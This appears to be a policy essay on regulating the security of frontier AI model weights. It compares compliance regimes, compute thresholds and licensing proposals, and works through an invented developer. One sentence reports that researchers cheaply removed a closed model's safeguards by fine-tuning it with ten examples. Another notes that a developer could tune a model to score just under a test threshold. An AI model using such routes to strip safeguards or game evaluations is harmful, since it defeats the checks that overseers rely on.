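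The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will apply. That could work well if the auditors help to shape the standards. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company that misses a date risks only embarrassment.

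None of the four layers specifically requires protection against the theft of weights. The accord calls on companies to keep models from breaking into other people's systems, which is a different task from keeping people out of the companies' own systems. Some measures, such as isolated networks, would help with both, and a company could include weight security in the standards it sets by January 31. But a company could pass an audit of every control in the accord even if a foreign intelligence service had already copied its weights.

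### Bills in Congress

Congress had several proposals before it in the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules for transparency, assessments and security testing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would make developers evaluate certain models before deployment. None of the three had become law by August.

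As the Congressional Research Service and Nolan describe them, these bills mainly concern who oversees models and how developers test them. Security testing could include attempts to steal weights, but a law would have to explicitly include such attempts to make companies prepare for them.

A federal law could also replace some state duties. New York can let developers meet a federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Illinois can accept a federal system in place of its whole act if that system includes equivalent outside audits. The Trump administration has opposed many state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Developers therefore have to prepare for state rules that federal courts might later strike down or Congress might override.

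### The dispute over voluntary and secret rules

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that it avoids stifling a fast-moving industry. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono considers the agreement in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

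Six companies signed an accord agreeing to have outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The accord allows for later laws, which companies may find easier to accept if they have already hired auditors and set standards.

Voluntary rules are weak because they depend most on the companies least inclined to follow them. Even under binding contracts, defense contractors neglected basic security when nobody checked. The accord includes outside checks, but the companies choose the auditors and write the standards, and no public body can reject either.

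Secrecy has drawn objections from both supporters and skeptics of strict regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said of the August framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, feared a hidden licensing regime "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's policy. Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge so that the public can question its decisions. Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights told Nolan that customers might prefer models that appear to have government approval, which would strengthen the largest companies.

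There is a good argument for keeping some details secret. A developer that knew the classified tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign military could learn which abilities American agencies consider most dangerous. The NRC keeps the details of its design basis threat secret but publishes the general rule. The administration could likewise publish who the August framework covers, what companies have agreed to do and which officials make the decisions, while keeping the tests and the exact threshold classified.

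## What transfers from the precedents to frontier AI

The 2025 RAND report by Mitch and colleagues is the closest study of what older security rules can teach AI regulators. They compared eight US compliance regimes (they write of seven but list eight). A compliance regime is a set of security requirements, plus the body that sets them and the checks and penalties that enforce them. The eight regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, payment cards, classified contracts, sensitive defense data, federal cloud services and health records. The researchers also reviewed the literature and, between January and March 2025, held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

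Few of the people interviewed for the study worked at AI developers, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration had just taken office. The study does not cover the pathogen program, export controls or website certificates. There is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are, so Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime protects best. Their evidence is more informative about why firms do or do not comply.

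### What a compliance regime needs

Mitch and colleagues identify four elements that every regime needs:

- Institutional capacity: someone must have the legal power, staff and expertise to run the regime. The office that enforces the US health privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.
- Security requirements: firms must know what to protect and how well. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unchanged for over a decade, and some sites found that it no longer fit them.
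- Verification: someone must check. The health regulator at first relied mainly on self-assessments, and when it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.
- Enforcement: firms must have something to lose. Most regulators first demand a plan to correct the problem, and keep fines for serious or repeated violations.

Two further principles are proportionality, which means matching the requirements to a firm's risk and resources, and engagement and transparency, which means consulting firms and explaining the rules openly. Proportionality should be easier in frontier AI than in health care, because a regulator could get to know every frontier developer, whereas the health care privacy law covers more than a million organizations. Current federal policy falls short on transparency because the administration has not published the framework it agreed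 with developers in August 2026.

### Three model regimes and a voluntary option

Mitch and colleagues sketch three regimes for AI. In the first, Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would have to submit security plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit inspectors. Government hackers would test their defenses. The regulator could fine a developer or suspend its training runs.

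The second regime works through federal purchasing. A developer whose models federal agencies use must pass an outside assessment and keep its authorization up to date. In the third, an industry consortium writes the standards, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models. Joining is voluntary, but members must accept the consortium's findings.

Under the fourth option, the government helps willing developers by sharing intelligence, vetting staff and testing defenses, but imposes no standards. Its tests can run longer than commercial ones, which typically last two or three months. In one test, a team from the cybersecurity agency CISA spent about eight months attacking a federal agency's network.

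| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low to moderate |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Lowest |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements. The rating for industry certification may be too pessimistic. Mitch and colleagues write that even the industry-run regimes they studied depend on powers granted by government. That is true of the electric grid, but card networks enforce their standards through private contracts. An AI consortium could gain similar enforcement power if the main cloud companies refused to rent computers to developers without a certificate. However, some cloud companies also build frontier models and might hesitate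 to police themselves or their customers.

Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one approach for everyone. They think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is more modest.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The government-enforced regime sorts models by the number of computational operations used to train them:

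| Tier | Operations in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 | A plan to stop nation-states, regular audits, attacks by government testers |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | Basic prescribed measures, a yearly audit |
| 3 | Fewer than 10^23 | Registration, basic prescribed measures, self-certification |

A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because developers already know roughly how much computing power they will use. As Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, this is a great advantage because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may have stolen it. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

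The proposed tiers' threshold of 10^26 training operations resembles the gram limits for nuclear material. However, five kilograms of uranium-235 can do the same damage every year, whereas 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year as algorithms improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the proposed tiers, those models would not be subject to the measures meant to stop nation-states. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same threshold, so they may miss some of the same models.

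The problem would grow with time. If better algorithms keep halving computing needs about every eight months, as they did from 2012 to 2023, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, well inside Tier 2. In less than seven years it would take fewer than 10^23, few enough for the developer to certify its own security.

Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. That suits a rule meant for the most advanced models of the day. If the rule is meant for models that can help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and the rule would gradually cover many more companies.

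Capability thresholds avoid this problem by testing for the danger itself, but they depend on accurate tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer can also partly control how well its model performs in a test, and has a reason to prefer a low score if a high one brings expensive duties.

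Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on loss alone would miss dangerous skills a model learns in that stage.

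It would make sense to use compute to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide how much security a model needs. The compute threshold could then be low, because a developer that crossed it would only have to pay for testing. Until the results came in, though, the developer would have to protect the weights as if the model were dangerous. Regulators could also look at a company's total computing power instead of the compute it used for one model. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company with a vast amount of it is likely to be near the frontier however efficient its training is.

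### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Frontier weights are expensive to produce, and the few companies that have them keep them in a limited number of places. Belfield estimated in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain for AI chips is narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods on the main international nuclear control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A regulator could therefore inspect companies thoroughly, vet the few people with access to weights and stage mock attacks, as nuclear regulators do.

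Four differences make other parts of the nuclear system less useful.

**Weights can be copied perfectly.** Material accounting therefore cannot detect their theft, because nothing is missing afterward. Advocates of strict security propose that developers keep a register of authorized copies, record every access and slow down outgoing data. These measures help, but a register cannot rule out other copies, and an intruder may alter the records, as the hacker did at the certificate authority DigiNotar. Since evidence of a theft may often never appear, a regulator has to test the defenses rather than wait for such evidence before acting.

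**A model in use serves huge numbers of people.** Plutonium can sit in a vault for years, but a developer earns money only when its model answers customers. This makes isolation less effective and rules based on users' nationality almost unworkable. But customers receive only answers, not the weights, so a developer can serve millions of people and still let very few employees copy the weights. Nevo wants developers to harden every interface to the weights, including those that staff use. Guarding the weights doesn't stop rivals from training their own models on the answers or buying training data, however. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that US firms sell such data to Chinese AI developers.

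**Weights lose value as rivals catch up.** In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the US lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A new employee could wait most of that time for a Top Secret clearance. The short commercial life of weights weakens every slow mechanism, including clearances and three-year certificates. It also makes protection easier in one respect, because delaying theft by a commercial rival for two years may be as good as preventing it forever, though a two-year-old model may still be enough for a terrorist.

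**Free substitutes for the best models appear some months later.** Unlike plutonium, capable AI models can be downloaded, because several developers publish them. This weakens export controls most, since a buyer who cannot get the best model can use one that is nearly as good. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, finds that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed sharply, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of cyberattack. Defenders of controls reply that a few months are valuable if software companies use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Dropping the strictest rules for a model once an equally capable one is public, as the EU's code of practice does, can also limit the burden on developers. If open models were eight months behind and a developer released a new model every four months, only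 about two of its models at a time would need the strictest protection.

### An invented developer

Suppose a company called Larch has 300 researchers, half of them foreign nationals, and $900 million in annual revenue. It has just trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The model finds software flaws better than any published model. Larch keeps one copy in its own data center for research and another in a rented data center to serve customers.

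The first step is to grade the model. By compute, it falls into Tier 2 and below the threshold in the three state laws. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, because the EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A capability test would probably put it in the top tier. Larch could therefore face anything from a yearly audit to a duty to stop foreign intelligence services, depending on which threshold the regulator chose.

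Grading the sites is simpler. A nuclear regulator adds up the material at neighboring buildings, but Larch's own data center and the one it rents each hold the complete model, so both need full protection. If the yearly chance of theft is 2% at each, the overall chance is about 4%. Cutting it to 0.1% at Larch's own site still leaves an overall chance of about 2.1%, because thieves can steal the model from the rented one. A rule that binds only Larch, and not its cloud company, would leave the risk at the rented site unchanged.

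Suppose that a developer must vet 120 employees who can copy the weights, and 60 of them are foreign. Requiring security clearances would exclude nearly all of those 60 and keep any new American hires waiting for months. The check for laboratory workers who handle dangerous pathogens would be too lenient. It bars citizens of state sponsors of terrorism, which do not include China, and American databases may contain little about someone who arrived last year.

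Larch can avoid much of this difficulty by letting only 20 people copy the weights. The other 280 researchers would run experiments through an interface that returns results but not the weights. Interviewing 20 people and their acquaintances is manageable, and Larch could probably fill those jobs with citizens if it had to. Nevo proposes that government agencies design a screening process for AI staff that does not slow hiring too much. That process might need exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Vetting the 20 would do little to protect algorithmic insights, which the other 280 also need.

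An export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would be far more disruptive. It would cut off all 150 foreign researchers at once, half of Larch's research team, even those who could use the model only through the interface. It would not remove any American who had been bribed.

Certification would help Larch win federal customers, but it might not require strong protection for the weights. Mitch and colleagues outline an authorization plan in which the security level depends on the data an agency gives the model and the decisions the model informs. If an agency used Larch's model only for personnel records, the lowest level could be enough, even though a thief could use the same model to attack a power grid. This makes sense for a program that protects government work, but it leaves out most of the harm a theft could do.

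The plan also calls for a new assessment after every major model update. If Larch made four major updates a year and each assessment took two months, assessments would take up eight months of every year. It would be more practical to certify the buildings, staff procedures and access systems, which change slowly, and to run a shorter check on each new model.

The last step is the audit. An auditor could compare Larch's plan with what its staff actually do, and testers could try to steal a harmless file the same size as the weights. The public might learn little from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.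 A security audit would contain even more that Larch could reasonably withhold, so a government official has to be able to read the full version.

Yearly audits can also miss lapses that happen between them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Evaluators who are there all year would notice more than an annual auditor. But they would also be insiders, so Larch would have to vet them too.

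If Larch failed its audit and did not fix the problems, fines might not deter it for long. Mitch and colleagues suggest penalties for critical violations that start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, with total fines capped at a share of revenue such as 2%. Larch would reach its cap of $18 million on the second day. Further delay would add nothing to the fines, so the regulator's power to suspend training would be a much stronger threat.

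### Security with state help

Private reactor operators can leave defense against attacks by enemy states to the government, but frontier developers cannot, even though foreign intelligence services are the attackers they are least able to stop. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the federal government must treat the security of frontier developers as its national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's CSET, adds that the government has intelligence and cybersecurity expertise that would help companies protect their systems.

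The national SL5 program that Nevo proposes is the most developed plan. It addresses the objection that strict security slows research, because preparing the tools does not commit anyone to using them. If a model turned out to be dangerous only after training, it would be too late to start building a secure data center, but the pilot data centers could house it. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and real employees' credentials, a kind of attack that no commercial tester can fully imitate.

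This is a convincing case for government help, but Nevo leaves open whether developers would have to adopt the tools, and a company racing its competitors might not use them. Government control also does not guarantee good security, as the break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site showed.

### Licensing through new institutions

Security rules protect a dangerous model after it exists, while licensing lets the government decide beforehand whether a developer is fit to make one. Belfield describes how licensing could develop in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit evidence that each run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do, and eventually need approval. Under this system, a developer that refused oversight could not acquire the chips it needs.

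To address the worry that national rules only help foreign competitors, Belfield also proposes an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects civilian nuclear programs, to check each country's rules. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. Developers in every country that depends on imported chips would then face similar requirements, which no purely national law can achieve.

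However, the plan relies heavily on computing power. Belfield acknowledges that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for it, and Kaplan reports such improvements. China also makes some of its own chips, so the threat of losing imports will probably weaken with time. Building the institutions could take decades, while the US lead may last only months.

Licensing also gives officials great power over individual companies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for options between inaction and an order like the one that took two leading models offline for 18 days. A licensing law could provide these options, for example by setting a deadline for fixing a fault, then imposing fines, and only then ordering a suspension.

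### The danger of concentrated power

Critics of restriction think it can make the world less safe as well as less fair. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that most countries cannot train a frontier model. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Open-weight models let other countries run AI on their own computers. If governments restrict those models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, informal channels and foreign providers that nobody audits.

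Some evidence supports this. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Gomes also argues that closing the weights leaves a basic weakness in place. In one experiment, researchers removed a closed model's safeguards by retraining it through its developer's service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

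RUSI is more concerned about who decides, because when officials set a secret threshold and negotiate with each company separately, outsiders cannot challenge the result, and a company that depends on government goodwill can hardly refuse a request. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where the AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law. It argues that common standards would make it easier for developers to resist political pressure.

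These arguments are much stronger against limits on who may use or publish a model than against requiring developers to secure weights they already keep private. Such a requirement would not stop a hospital in Brazil from running an open model. The smuggling case and the survey show that people evade restrictions on access, but neither is evidence that stronger security at a frontier developer would lead to more misuse.

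Strict security could still concentrate power through its cost. If only three companies could afford SL5, a rule requiring it for the most capable models would prevent anyone else from developing them. The full-size secure data centers in Nevo's plan could ease this problem if smaller developers could rent space in them. But the government would own the buildings, and the officials who controlled access would also have power over every company inside.
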